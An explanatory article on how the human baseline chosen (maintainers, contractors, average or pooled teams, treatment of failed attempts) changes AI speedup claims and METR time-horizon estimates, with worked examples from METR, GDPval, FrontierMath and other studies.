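# How the Choice of Human Baseline Changes Claims of AI Speedup

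## How a speedup figure depends on the human it is compared with

A human baseline is the human performance that researchers compare an AI system with. In claims about speed, it is usually the time a person needs to complete a piece of work. Speedup is that time divided by the time the same work takes a person using AI, or AI alone. A speedup of 2x means the work takes half as long, and "ten times faster" means it takes a tenth as long.

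Speedup figures appear in product announcements, economic forecasts and arguments about how soon AI will speed up AI research itself. The AI's time is easy to get because software logs it. To get the human time, evaluators have to find people, give them the task, time them and decide what to do about those who fail, or else guess. Two careful evaluators can get human times for the same task that differ fivefold, and their speedups will then differ fivefold too.

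### Three comparisons that are easy to confuse

The simplest speedup figure divides the time a person takes to do a whole task alone by the time an AI takes to do it alone. *GDPval* (2025), which introduced OpenAI's benchmark of tasks from professional jobs, calls this the "naive ratio" because it doesn't account for the quality of the output or the time it takes to put that output to use.

Another comparison is between a person with AI and a person without it. This comparison measures uplift, the change AI makes to what people achieve, and the time counted includes everything the person does. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a paper on the economic value that AI systems produce per unit of energy, has experts do tasks with and without AI. The assisted time includes setting the AI up, monitoring it, waiting for it, and reviewing and correcting its work. On some tasks the assisted time can exceed the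 unassisted time, which makes the speedup less than 1x. Different people annotated the two conditions, so differences between them may explain part of any gap.

The time horizon is also given in hours, but unlike a speedup, it measures the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure. To estimate it, METR assigns each task a human time, has the AI attempt the task several times, and finds the human time at which the AI's success rate falls to one half. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives GPT-4's horizon as about four minutes, which means GPT-4 succeeds about half the time on a task that takes a person four minutes, such as looking up a fact.

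That calculation does not include the AI's running time. An agent would have the same two-hour horizon whether it finished a two-hour task in five minutes or five hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes the measurements, describes agents as typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. It gives no exact times because these vary greatly with the provider and the set-up.

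Readers mix these things up often enough that METR's staff have complained. The journalist Derek Thompson quotes one of them, Sydney Von Arx, on the many ways people are "reading too much into the graph". According to a METR note on the measure's limits, turning a horizon into a speedup would also require measuring how long a person spends prompting the AI, waiting, checking its output and writing code by hand, for tasks of a given length and an AI of a given horizon.

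Speedups and time horizons both rise when the human time is longer and fall when it is shorter, even though the AI hasn't changed.

### One task, six speedups

Suppose an AI agent fixes a bug for a software team in 12 minutes, and a person then spends 18 minutes reviewing the fix. To work out the speedup, the team needs to know how long the job would have taken by hand. A maintainer, who regularly looks after this code, would need 40 minutes. A contractor who had never seen the code would need 200 minutes. The person who wrote the task description guessed 120 minutes.

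| Source of the human time | Human time | Speedup with review (30 min) | Speedup without review (12 min) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainer | 40 min | 1.3x | 3.3x |
| Task author's guess | 120 min | 4x | 10x |
| Contractor | 200 min | 6.7x | 16.7x |

The team could announce that AI fixes bugs ten times faster, but that figure would rest on a guess and leave out the review. Using the same agent on the same bug saves the team ten minutes if the maintainer would otherwise have done the job, while 6.7x is a fair description if the team would have hired the contractor. The baseline should be whoever would really have done the work, but published figures often appear without any indication of who that is.

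The numbers are invented, but the fivefold gap between maintainer and contractor is modest. *Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks* reports that when METR tried issues from one of its own code repositories, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the usual maintainers. The choice of baseline would change a time horizon by the same factor. An agent that fixes half of all bugs like this one has a horizon of 40 minutes measured against the maintainer, and three hours and 20 minutes measured against the contractor.

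*Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, works through real figures from GDPval. An expert takes 404 minutes on an average task, and GPT-5 drafts the same deliverable in about 4.5, for a naive speedup of about 90x. But an expert needs 109 minutes to review a draft, so if someone reviews every draft, the speedup cannot exceed 3.56x. Even if the model produced drafts instantly, that limit would rise only to 3.7x.

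Some drafts also fail the review. *GDPval* allows for this with a second formula, in which the expert tries the model once and redoes the task if the draft is not good enough:

speedup = H / (M + R + (1 − w) × H)

Here H is the human time, M the model's time, R the review time, and w the share of drafts that graders rate better than the expert's own work. For GPT-5, w is 39%. If the expert had to redo all the other drafts from scratch, the speedup would be about 1.1x. The actual speedup is probably between 1.1x and 3.56x, because a draft that isn't rated better than the expert's work may still be usable or need only a small repair. Both figures assume that the reviewer catches every bad draft.

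Human time appears in both the numerator and the denominator of this formula, which limits how much a slow baseline can inflate the speedup. If the agent in the invented example fails one time in four, and the person then fixes the bug from scratch, the maintainer's average time is 12 + 18 + 10 = 40 minutes, the same as without the agent. The contractor's average is 80 minutes, a speedup of 2.5x. At this failure rate, the speedup can never exceed 4x, however slow the person is.

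### The choices inside a human time

A single number for "how long this takes a person" settles at least six questions:

- Who did the work? METR's baseliners, the people it recruits so that it can record their time and success, are skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average, but they come to each task with little or no knowledge of the project behind it.
- How did the evaluators combine several attempts? METR takes the geometric mean of the successful ones, and METR puts the ordinary average about 25% higher.
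- Did anyone hold a stopwatch? For 29% of the 228 tasks that Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed, METR had no valid timings and used an expert's value.
- Under what conditions did people work? METR generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI and asks them to finish as quickly as possible, which is not how most people spend a working day.
- What did the comparison group have? In the pilot behind METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people using a newer model worked 1.8 times as fast as people using an older one, and nobody worked without AI.
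- Which tasks count? People take on different work once AI makes some of it cheap, and in a note on this shift METR (2026) reasons that a list of tasks from before AI should, other things equal, give a lower bound on uplift.

### Errors that shift a level and errors that change a trend

How much a wrong human time matters depends on the claim that rests on it. Suppose METR's baseliners took exactly twice as long on every task as the people it would ideally have timed. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gives the probability that an AI completes a task as

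p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

where t is the task's human time, h is the AI's 50% horizon, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is an S-shaped curve that equals one half when t = h. If every t doubles, doubling h leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Every AI's horizon therefore doubles, the old ones along with the new, and the growth from one to the next stays as it was. This is a constant-factor error. It shifts the level and leaves the trend alone.

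Forecasters can tolerate a fairly large error in the human baseline. For example, if horizons double every four months, a baseline that is two times too slow makes the forecast date for reaching a given horizon four months too early, and one that is ten times too slow makes it about 13 months too early. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical critique, reaches a similar result from the data. It argues that METR's 80% horizons are too long by roughly a factor of ten, and finds that correcting them moves forecasts by no more than about a year. A single speedup figure is more sensitive to the baseline, because a human time that is ten times too long makes the naive speedup ten times too high.

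Errors in the recorded human times distort the trend if they grow or shrink with task length, because newer AIs' horizons are measured on longer tasks. METR's tasks span roughly a factor of 10,000 in human time, or about 13 doublings. If the recorded times were right for the shortest tasks and drifted to twice too long for the longest, the span would look like 14 doublings, and the doubling time would be only about 7% too short. The same twofold drift distorts the trend much more over a brief period. If horizons grew from two hours to eight, which is two doublings, but evaluators recorded the eight-hour tasks as 16-hour ones, they would count three doublings, and progress would look 50% faster than it was. The METR note reports a similar concern from Tom Cunningham, a colleague of its author, that METR could be misjudging how much progress accelerated in 2025 because most of the longer tasks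 have no timed baselines.

The most direct test so far suggests that errors in the human times affect METR's time horizons much more than the growth trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people shifted the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47%. One possible bias remains untested for lack of data. If stronger baseliners took the harder tasks, the measured human times for long tasks are too short, and horizons have grown faster than METR's chart suggests.

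Random error in the human times also affects some models' horizons more than others. METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within about 3x of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within 4x. The tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately those whose times were too long by chance, and the strongest AIs' horizons depend most on those tasks. Correcting for this might lower the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though METR cannot rule out anything from no reduction to 60%.

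The choice of baseline can have uneven effects, as Holmes and Schmitt (2026) show in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*. They took their human times from a public site that records how soon after a problem's publication each user solves it. They then recomputed the AIs' 50% horizons, basing the human time on the fastest solver, the five fastest, and so on up to the fifty fastest.

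| | Fastest solver | Five fastest | Fifty fastest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human time per problem | 0.26 h | 0.43 h | 3.25 h |
| GPT-5.4 horizon | 2.7 h | 4.3 h | 107 h |
| Claude Opus 4.6 horizon | 2.7 h | 3.4 h | 37.5 h |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro horizon | 1.7 h | 2.6 h | 44.9 h |

Between the first column and the last, the average human time rises 12.5-fold, while the horizons rise 40-fold, 14-fold and 26-fold, and Gemini overtakes Claude. A constant factor would have raised all three horizons equally and kept their order. The last column is the least reliable because the site's clock starts when a problem appears, and later solvers may have begun hours or days afterwards. Holmes and Schmitt prefer to use the five fastest solvers for that reason.

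Even if the human times were perfect, equal steps on the chart would not be equally difficult. Nguyen and Fithian find that METR's 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than its two-minute tasks. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

The biggest change in trend comes from accounting for how often humans succeed, rather than from how their time is measured. People also fail at long tasks, so *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* replaces the fixed 50% threshold with the success rate of METR's own baseliners, and measures the task length up to which an AI is more reliable than they are. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, while METR's 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period.

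## Who is timed: experts, newcomers and people who know the project

Evaluators usually describe the people they time as experts. The word covers three properties, each of which affects completion time differently. General skill is how well someone reasons, programs and learns in any subject. Domain experience is what someone has learned in a field, such as how to train a language model or assemble DNA. Context is knowledge of a particular project or organisation that is not in the task instructions, such as which script produces a given chart and why a colleague wrote the script that way.

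A person can have a lot of experience but little context on a particular project, or the reverse. An engineer with 20 years' experience has no context on the first morning of a new job, while a junior colleague who has looked after the code for a year has plenty. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced METR's time horizon, notes that junior engineers often need weeks of onboarding before they contribute anything of economic value.

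### METR's test on its own code

Kwa and colleagues compared how long maintainers and outside contractors took to resolve recent issues (requests for a fix or a change) from one of METR's internal repositories. They used five issues and split one into two unrelated jobs, making six tasks. METR's staff needed this work done anyway. The maintainers' times cover all six tasks and the contractors' times cover four. Three AI models, which could not have seen the solutions in training, each tried every task at least five times.

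Maintainers graded the solutions by hand, as they would a colleague's proposed change. They gave a solution 1 if they could merge it as it was, 0.75 if it had trivial faults, 0.25 if it needed small changes first, and 0 if it needed a fundamental rework.

| Issue | Maintainer | Contractor | Contractor's score | Ratio | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 min | 81 min | 1 | 16x | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
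| 8 | 20 min | 113 min | 0.25 | 5.7x | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9-1 | 235 min | no time | – | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9-2 | 5 min | 69 min | 1 | 14x | 0 | 1 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 20 min | no time | – | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 5 min | 93 min | 0.75 | 19x | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

METR summarizes the gap between contractors and maintainers as 5x to 18x. The low end comes from issue 8, where the contractor spent 113 minutes on a fix that still needed changes, so a finished fix would have taken longer. On the three issues where contractors produced mergeable fixes, they took 14 to 19 times as long as maintainers. One of these, 9-2, was a slight variant of the task the maintainer did.

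Missing context explains much of this. The description of issue 8 consists of a short title and the sentence "Currently the hierarchical bootstrapping does not reweight runs." A contractor has to work out which runs, weights and file are involved, which whoever wrote the analysis already knows. But contractors also lacked domain experience. According to Kwa and colleagues, they had questions like "what is bootstrapping again?", which concerns a common statistical technique, not METR's code. METR's staff may also simply be faster programmers. Samuel Albanie, a machine-learning researcher who commented on the paper, attributes a gap of roughly 10x mainly to onboarding, but adds that METR's hiring probably selects for people who are good at such tasks. The experiment can't separate the effects of context, domain experience and programming speed.

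The AI models had a different weakness. They were familiar with the tools and techniques but had trouble with the larger context of a real codebase. Issue 11 only required adding comments to ten Python files, which took a maintainer about five minutes, but none of the models completed it in roughly 30 attempts.

Kwa and colleagues checked which human times better predicted the models' success. They put o1's 50% horizon at 39 minutes, so o1 should succeed more often than not on tasks of five or 20 minutes. Going by the maintainers' times, it did much worse, scoring zero on both 20-minute tasks and on one of the three five-minute ones. By the contractors' times, the four tasks the contractors timed were all longer than o1's horizon, and doing well on two of them is roughly what METR's curve would predict. The model did well on the two tasks that took the contractors the least time and failed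 the two that took the most, though with only four tasks this would happen by chance one time in six. Kwa and colleagues suggest that time horizons may correspond better to the labour of people with little context.

There are only four pairs of times, and three of the maintainer times are just "5 minutes". If one of those was actually eight minutes, a ratio of 19x would drop to 12x. The three models date from 2024 and are far behind current ones. The human times are probably less outdated, although contractors who can now ask an AI to explain an unfamiliar codebase might be less far behind maintainers.

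People who know an organisation still have some advantage over current AI. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real work tasks from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. None of the models met the group's standard for its own employees. The test assessed whether the work was good enough, so it doesn't provide an estimate of speedup, and the models' lack of context about the organisation is only one possible reason they fell short.

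### What the gap does to a speedup

Suppose a current AI agent correctly fixes each of METR's four timed issues in five minutes, an invented figure, and a maintainer then checks each fix in 3.5 minutes, the average time METR's maintainers took to grade a solution. Fixing and checking all four issues takes 34 minutes. The contractors needed 356 minutes for the same issues, and the maintainers needed 35. The agent is 10.5 times as fast as the contractors and almost exactly as fast as the maintainers.

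Maintainers can gain more than this if they do other work while the agent runs, because then only the 14 minutes of checking count and the speedup is 2.5x. A company without maintainers would gain less than 10.5x because it would have to pay an outsider to do the checking. METR's contractors took eight minutes per solution, which would reduce the speedup to 6.8x. They also graded less consistently, with a correlation of 50 to 60% between different contractors' scores, compared with 88 to 91% between maintainers' scores.

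The ratios are largest for work that takes an existing team very little time. Maintainers spent 290 minutes on the six tasks, but only 15 of those minutes went to the three tasks with ratios of 14x to 19x. An agent that did those three tasks instantly and perfectly would save the maintainers about 5% of the 290 minutes.

The ratio of contractor to maintainer time may well shrink as tasks get longer, because a newcomer only has to learn the codebase once. The contractors averaged 81 minutes on the five-minute issues and took 113 on the 20-minute one. A fixed start-up time of about 70 minutes plus roughly twice the maintainer's time would fit those figures. On that pattern, a contractor would need nine and a half hours for the 235-minute task, only 2.4 times as long as the maintainer. This estimate is weak because it extends a line through so few points, one of them an unfinished fix, but the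 general idea is plausible.

If the gap between contractor and maintainer times shrinks as tasks get longer, switching to maintainer times would reduce the time estimates for short tasks far more than for long ones, and AI progress would look faster.

SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real fixes to public software projects, provides some evidence that human baselines depend on how well people know the code. Its human times are estimates for an engineer who has spent a few hours getting to know the code. Kwa and colleagues found that time horizons based on those estimates doubled about every 70 days, while horizons on METR's own tasks doubled every 143 days for models from 2024. They suggest that the SWE-bench estimates understate how long contractors would take, especially on the easiest tasks. The two sets of tasks also differ in other ways, so familiarity with the code may not explain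 the whole difference.

### How skilled METR's baseliners are

METR designed most of its tasks to need little context, so the contractors' lack of it should matter less than it did in the repository test, but it still has an effect. METR's staff watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that baseliners spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of things such as how to forward a network port. On tasks of five to 15 minutes, baseliners spent between 25% and 75% of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

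The baseliners' general skill has the opposite effect. Most of them attended one of the world's top 100 universities, and Kwa and colleagues think they are probably much more skilled than the average software engineer. If so, an average engineer with equally little context would need more time than METR's baseliners did. The best engineers would need less. Nobody has measured either difference on METR's tasks, so it's hard to say how far the effects of high skill and missing context cancel out. METR says its times are probably too long for people who already know a project.

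Domain experience also varies within the pool. The software engineers have more than the people who attempt machine-learning or cybersecurity tasks. METR tries to match people to tasks but doesn't expect perfect matches, and some failed attempts seem to come from people who lacked the necessary expertise. How METR treats those failures is a separate choice from whom it recruits.

The people timed for METR's chart also vary with task length. METR timed its own employees on the shortest tasks, which take one to 30 seconds, and mostly contractors on the longer ones. *WeirdML Time Horizons* (2026), an analysis based on a different benchmark, instead uses a "median AI researcher" working without AI as its reference person, and warns that this is one reason its horizons are not directly comparable with METR's.

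### Average, best and pooled performance

After choosing whom to test, evaluators have to decide how to combine people's results into one baseline. A competition that Epoch AI held in 2025 shows how much this choice can matter. To get a human baseline for FrontierMath, its benchmark of 300 hard mathematics questions, Epoch AI brought about 40 people to MIT. They worked in eight teams of four or five and had four and a half hours to answer 23 questions, with access to the internet but not AI. Epoch AI compared their results with those of o4-mini-medium, then the leading AI system on the benchmark.

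| | Competition questions | Reweighted to match the full benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Average team | 19% | 30% |
| Best team | 26% | not given |
| Solved by at least one team | 35% | 52% |
| o4-mini-medium | 22% | 37% |

The AI beat the average team, lost to the best team and was well behind the teams' pooled score, so a journalist could truthfully have reported that either the AI or the humans did better, depending on which human score was the baseline.

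The average probably understates what experts can do, because many of the participants, though very able, lacked experience in the relevant fields. They had to show exceptional mathematical ability, for example through a PhD or a strong record in undergraduate competitions, but most teams were about half undergraduates. The advanced questions covered topology, algebraic geometry, combinatorics and number theory, and none of the eight teams had an expert in all four.

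The pooled score makes up for experts missing from individual teams, because one team's topologist and another team's number theorist can both count. But it also gives people several tries at each question, as Epoch AI notes, while the AI had one. Epoch AI estimated that human performance on the competition questions lay between the two figures, at about 20 to 30%.

The reweighting is meant to correct for the competition's larger share of research-level questions (70%, compared with 40% in the full benchmark). Epoch AI doubted that it worked, because the same reweighting gives o4-mini-medium 37%, but the model scored only 19% when Epoch AI ran it on the full benchmark. If the reweighting inflates the human scores as much as the AI's, the true human baseline is well below 30 to 52%.

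Pooling has a very different effect on speed, because it makes the humans look slower. The average team solved about 4.4 questions, or one every 62 minutes, which is about five person-hours per correct answer for a team of about five people. All eight teams together solved eight different questions in about 180 person-hours, or 22.5 person-hours per question. The AI took between five and 20 minutes per question and got five of the 23 right, so it needed between 23 and 92 minutes per correct answer.

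| Human time per solved question | Speedup of o4-mini-medium |
|---|---|
| Average team, by the clock (62 min) | 0.7x to 2.7x |
| Average team, in person-hours (5.1 h) | 3.4x to 13x |
| All teams pooled, in person-hours (22.5 h) | 15x to 59x |

These are rough calculations from a competition that wasn't designed to measure speed. But they show that the pooled baseline, which makes people look most capable, also makes them look slowest, because several teams spent hours solving the same questions.

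AI has since overtaken all of these human scores. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, whose problems are harder than those in the competition. AI is now ahead whether the human baseline is 19% or 52%, but the choice of baseline still matters for claims about speed.

Some newer tests have no human time to compare against. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* presents 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all still unsolved in August 2026. If an AI solves one in an hour, nobody can calculate its speedup over a person, because no person has solved the problem.

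### Specialists and the general public

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), a set of biology tasks for AI agents, used a narrow definition of an expert. Participants needed a PhD in molecular biology, computational biology or a similar field, or equivalent industry experience. They also needed at least a year of laboratory experience with molecular biology or cloning and two years of Python programming. Nine to 13 people attempted each task, with up to five hours each.

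The 12 experts averaged only 0.33 out of 1 on a task that involved designing DNA fragments, and nine experts averaged only 0.20 on one that involved programming a laboratory robot. Liu and colleagues report that every AI model they tested beat the median expert on the tasks for which it had a score, but the human line in their main chart shows the mean.

The experts' scores varied so much that how far AI was ahead of them depends on the statistic used. Kimi K2.5, one of the AI models, scored 0.75 on the DNA task, more than twice the experts' mean. But that put it only at the 58th percentile among them, so about five of the 12 experts did at least as well. Claude Opus 4.6 refused more than half of the samples but got a perfect score on those it answered. This put it at the 92nd percentile, presumably because one expert also had a perfect score.

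These experts may also have been better biologists than their scores suggest. The tasks required them to write code, and several made programming errors. Biologists would normally design DNA fragments with a dedicated tool or by hand. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on who counts as an expert, and that other groups would get different results.

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind propose testing a much broader group, a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. They chose this group because they want to measure how close AI is to having the full range of human cognitive abilities, from perception and memory to social understanding. For each ability, they would report the percentage of people that an AI outperforms. They also want evaluators to measure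 how fast AI systems respond.

A representative sample suits a test of whether an AI can learn a new rule or read a social situation, because the result should not depend on a handful of PhD biologists. But such a sample would be useless for timing specialist work. Most adults could not fix METR's bootstrapping code in any reasonable time, so there would be hardly any successful attempts to time. Those who succeeded would be programmers, so the baseline would again be an expert one.

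Burnell and colleagues also considered asking whether an AI matches the best person in the sample. They point out that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. The best result also depends on how many people took part, since the fastest of 100 people will usually beat the fastest of ten drawn from the same population. An evaluator who compares AI with the best human attempt should at least give the number of attempts.

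### Choosing the person who fits the question

*Two red-team critiques* argues that METR's low-context baseliners are the wrong people to time if the question is when AI will automate programming jobs, because most software development depends on context that developers have had time to acquire. Choosing tasks that need little context makes the comparison with AI fairer, but the paper objects that it also makes the tasks less like real jobs. METR partly agrees. It describes its two-hour tasks as what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, and says that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can do eight hours of an established professional's normal work.

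A contractor's time is a good baseline for a company that would otherwise have hired a contractor for a single job. It is less suitable if the company keeps hiring the same person, who will know the code better on the tenth issue than on the first. The contractor's hours also leave out the maintainer's time for checking the work, which the company has to pay for whether the fix comes from a person or an AI.

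For a team that wants to know how much faster AI would make it, the maintainer's time is the right baseline. The maintainer has already spent the time to learn the project, whether or not the team uses AI. METR used this baseline in a later trial with developers working on code they already knew.

The appropriate human baseline changes if the maintainer leaves. On METR's four timed issues, knowing the code saved about 80 minutes per issue. If a replacement needs a month of onboarding, or about 167 working hours, they would have to fix around 125 such issues to recover that time. A company with only a few issues left would do better to hire a contractor or use an AI than to train a replacement, so the relevant comparison is between the contractor and the AI.

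The choice of human baseline gets harder once AI systems have context of their own. Albanie argues that the models in METR's test lacked information that human staff absorb over months, including chat threads, emails, future plans and the history of earlier work. Models can read such material much faster than people, so he expects them to gain at least most of the benefit people get from onboarding. The failures on issue 11 are a reason for some doubt, since the models struggled with the codebase they did have, but those models are now two years old.

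If Albanie is right, an agent with a company's whole archive could be many times faster than a contractor who has only the task description. Part of that speedup would come from the archive. An evaluator could measure how much by giving a contractor the archive and time to read it, or by running the agent without it.

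## Turning recorded attempts into one human time per task

After choosing whom to time, evaluators collect several attempts at each task, some fast, some slow and some failed. They have to turn these into a single human time, and reasonable methods can give times that differ threefold. METR's calculation is a useful example because METR publishes its data, and other people have recomputed the results with different choices.

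### From attempts to a time horizon

METR's calculation has five steps:

1. Baseliners attempt each task on the same platform as the AI agents, while METR records their screens and audio to prevent cheating.
2. METR keeps the attempts that reached the task's target score and drops the rest.
3. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times. This success-only time becomes the task's human time.
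4. Each AI attempts each task several times (eight in the original paper, six now), and METR fits a curve relating the AI's success rate to the human time.
5. METR reads off the human time at which the curve passes 50%.

The curve in step 4 has the formula

p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

As before, p is the AI's chance of success, t is the human time, h is the AI's 50% horizon, and β is the steepness of the curve. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. METR estimates h and β separately for each AI.

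The formula is easier to read as odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^β

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), the original version of the time-horizon paper, gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. These figures imply a β of almost exactly 1, so the model's odds of success are h/t. It should complete about two thirds of half-hour tasks and one third of two-hour tasks.

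METR's software finds the values of h and β that make the AI's actual record of successes and failures most probable. Each task in a family of similar tasks gets less weight, so a task from a family of 16 counts a quarter as much as a task with no similar ones.

A model with a 50% success rate across a set of tasks rarely has a 50% chance of succeeding on each one. METR reports that, among tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third, and has mixed results on the rest.

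The human baseline affects this calculation only through t, which METR treats as exact whether it comes from five successes or one. For the 2025 paper, METR had 286 successes from roughly 460 attempts (about 62%) at its longer tasks. The tasks came from HCAST, a set of software tasks that take from a minute to about 30 hours, and RE-Bench, a set of eight-hour machine-learning research tasks. Elsewhere the paper counts 558 attempts, which would make the success rate 51%. The larger number may include attempts that METR threw out for problems such as the use of forbidden AI tools.

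METR handled some tasks differently. It gave every RE-Bench task a human time of eight hours and set the passing score at the average reached by people who had worked for seven to nine hours. For its shortest tasks, which take seconds, METR wrote 71 questions and removed those that more than one baseliner got wrong. This filtering is part of the reason people succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts at these tasks.

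### Geometric and arithmetic means

Suppose five people attempt a task. Three finish, after one, two and four hours, and two give up after six hours. METR would use the geometric mean of the successful times, which is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, or 2 hours. The arithmetic mean of those times is about 2.3 hours.

Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean because it predicted AI success better and because human completion times are roughly log-normal. In a log-normal distribution, people who take twice as long as usual are about as common as people who take half as long. The geometric mean therefore estimates how long a typical person takes, whereas a few very slow people pull the arithmetic mean upwards.

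The gap between the arithmetic and geometric means depends on how much people's times vary. In its March note, METR estimates that the natural logarithms of individual times have a standard deviation of 0.78, so times typically differ from the geometric mean by a factor of about 2.2 in either direction. In a large sample, the arithmetic mean would be about 36% higher than the geometric mean (e^(0.78²/2) ≈ 1.36). With only three or four successes per task, the expected gap is 23 to 26%, which is consistent with METR's figure of about 25%.

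The arithmetic mean is better for a claim about labour saved. If a company has 100 different people each do a task like this one and all of them finish, it pays for about 233 hours of work, not 200. The geometric mean is reasonable for a time horizon, and a difference of 25% is small compared with other errors in the human times. The typical random error is about 1.5x for a geometric mean of four successes and 2.2x for a single success.

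### People who gave up

Both means leave out the two people who gave up after six hours. They would have needed more than six hours, but nobody knows how much more. Statisticians handle such incomplete records with survival analysis, named for its use in medical studies where some patients are still alive when the study ends.

The Kaplan-Meier method, a standard form of survival analysis, estimates the share of people who would still be working after each length of time. One of the five people finishes after one hour, leaving 80% still working. One of the remaining four finishes after two hours, leaving 60%, and one of the remaining three finishes after four hours, leaving 40%. The median human time is four hours because that is when the share first drops below half. Fitting a log-normal curve to all five attempts gives a median of 4.1 hours.

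For an employer who pays for failed attempts and can't tell in advance who will succeed, the relevant figure is total hours worked divided by the number of successes. The five people worked 19 hours between them and completed the task three times, or 6.3 hours per success.

| Treatment of the five attempts | Human time | Speedup of an AI that takes 12 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of successes | 2 h | 10x |
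| Arithmetic mean of successes | 2.3 h | 12x |
| Median, with failures as "longer than 6 hours" | 4 h | 20x |
| Hours worked per success | 6.3 h | 32x |

The last row is fair only if the evaluator counts the time the AI spends on failed attempts too. An AI that succeeds on half its attempts spends 24 minutes per success, which reduces the speedup from 32x to 16x.

Dropping failures therefore makes AI look worse than it is. Successful times come disproportionately from faster people, so METR records the task as shorter than it would be for a typical baseliner. An AI that completes this task gets credit for a two-hour task instead of a four-hour one. If METR made the same error on every task, all its time horizons would be half as long as they should be.

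The bias is probably largest on long tasks, where often fewer than half of the baseliners succeeded. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this and say they may therefore be underestimating the pace of AI progress.

They dropped failures anyway, partly because it would have been hard to collect enough attempts to estimate, for each task, how the chance of success rises with time. They also wanted to exclude failures with causes that don't apply to AI, such as boredom, interruptions or a mismatch between the person's expertise and the task.

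METR's pay scheme caused some of these failures. METR paid contractors for up to eight hours on a task, with bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than other baseliners. Kwa and colleagues say this encouraged contractors to guess quickly, or to give up early and move on to tasks where they expected to earn more.

Suppose every success earns the same bonus. A contractor with a 25% chance of finishing a task in three more hours can expect a twelfth of a bonus per hour. A new task with an 80% chance of success within one hour offers almost ten times as much. A capable contractor who wants bonuses would drop the first task, and METR's reviewers did see people give up on tasks that seemed within their abilities.

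METR's reply is strongest when the people who gave up lacked the right expertise. METR set out to measure how long a qualified person needs, and if the two who gave up in the example were web developers attempting a cryptography task, two hours is a better estimate of that than four.

The reply is weaker for people who got bored or found better-paid work. Someone who leaves after six hours for any reason has still shown that six hours was not enough for them. Survival analysis gives little weight to people who leave early, so an evaluator doesn't need to drop them to keep them from distorting the result. If the two people had given up after half an hour, the Kaplan-Meier median would be two hours, the same as the success-only time.

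But survival analysis assumes that people who leave a task would have needed about as long as those who stay. METR's contractors had a financial reason to leave tasks they expected to take a long time, and if they did so, even the Kaplan-Meier median is too short. The pay scheme is a good reason not to treat a failure as proof that someone couldn't do the task, but it also makes times based only on successes more likely to be too short. METR accepts in its January note on the limits of time horizons that survival analysis would lengthen its human times.

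### The human time horizon

Kwa and colleagues also ran METR's calculation on people, treating each baseliner's attempt like an AI's attempt, and found a 50% horizon of about 1.5 hours. They had expected about eight hours, since that was how long METR would pay people to work on a task.

Taken at face value, this figure meant that AI would overtake skilled professionals at METR's tasks within seven months of the 2025 paper. Kwa and colleagues thought the figure was too low because so many of the human failures seemed to result from the pay scheme.

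The calculation is also partly circular, because the same people's successes determine how long each task is. In the example with five people, three succeed at what METR records as a two-hour task. If METR recorded it as a four-hour task, the same attempts would imply a longer human horizon. The AIs' horizons would rise too, so this problem affects the comparison between people and AI less than it affects either horizon.

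AI models have since far exceeded 1.5 hours. GPT-5 reached about two hours and 17 minutes in 2025, and METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours in its March note.

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that even imperfect data on human failures are more useful than a fixed 50% threshold, because an AI could outperform people at every task length and still have a finite 50% horizon. The post instead looks for the task length at which the AI's success curve crosses the human curve.

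Setting the two curves equal gives the crossing point T:

log T = (β log h − b log k) / (β − b)

Here h and β are the AI's horizon and slope, as before, and k and b are the corresponding values for people. Most of the AIs in the post had steeper curves than people, so they did better than people on short tasks and worse on long ones. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2.3 hours but was more reliable than METR's baseliners on tasks of up to 4.5 hours.

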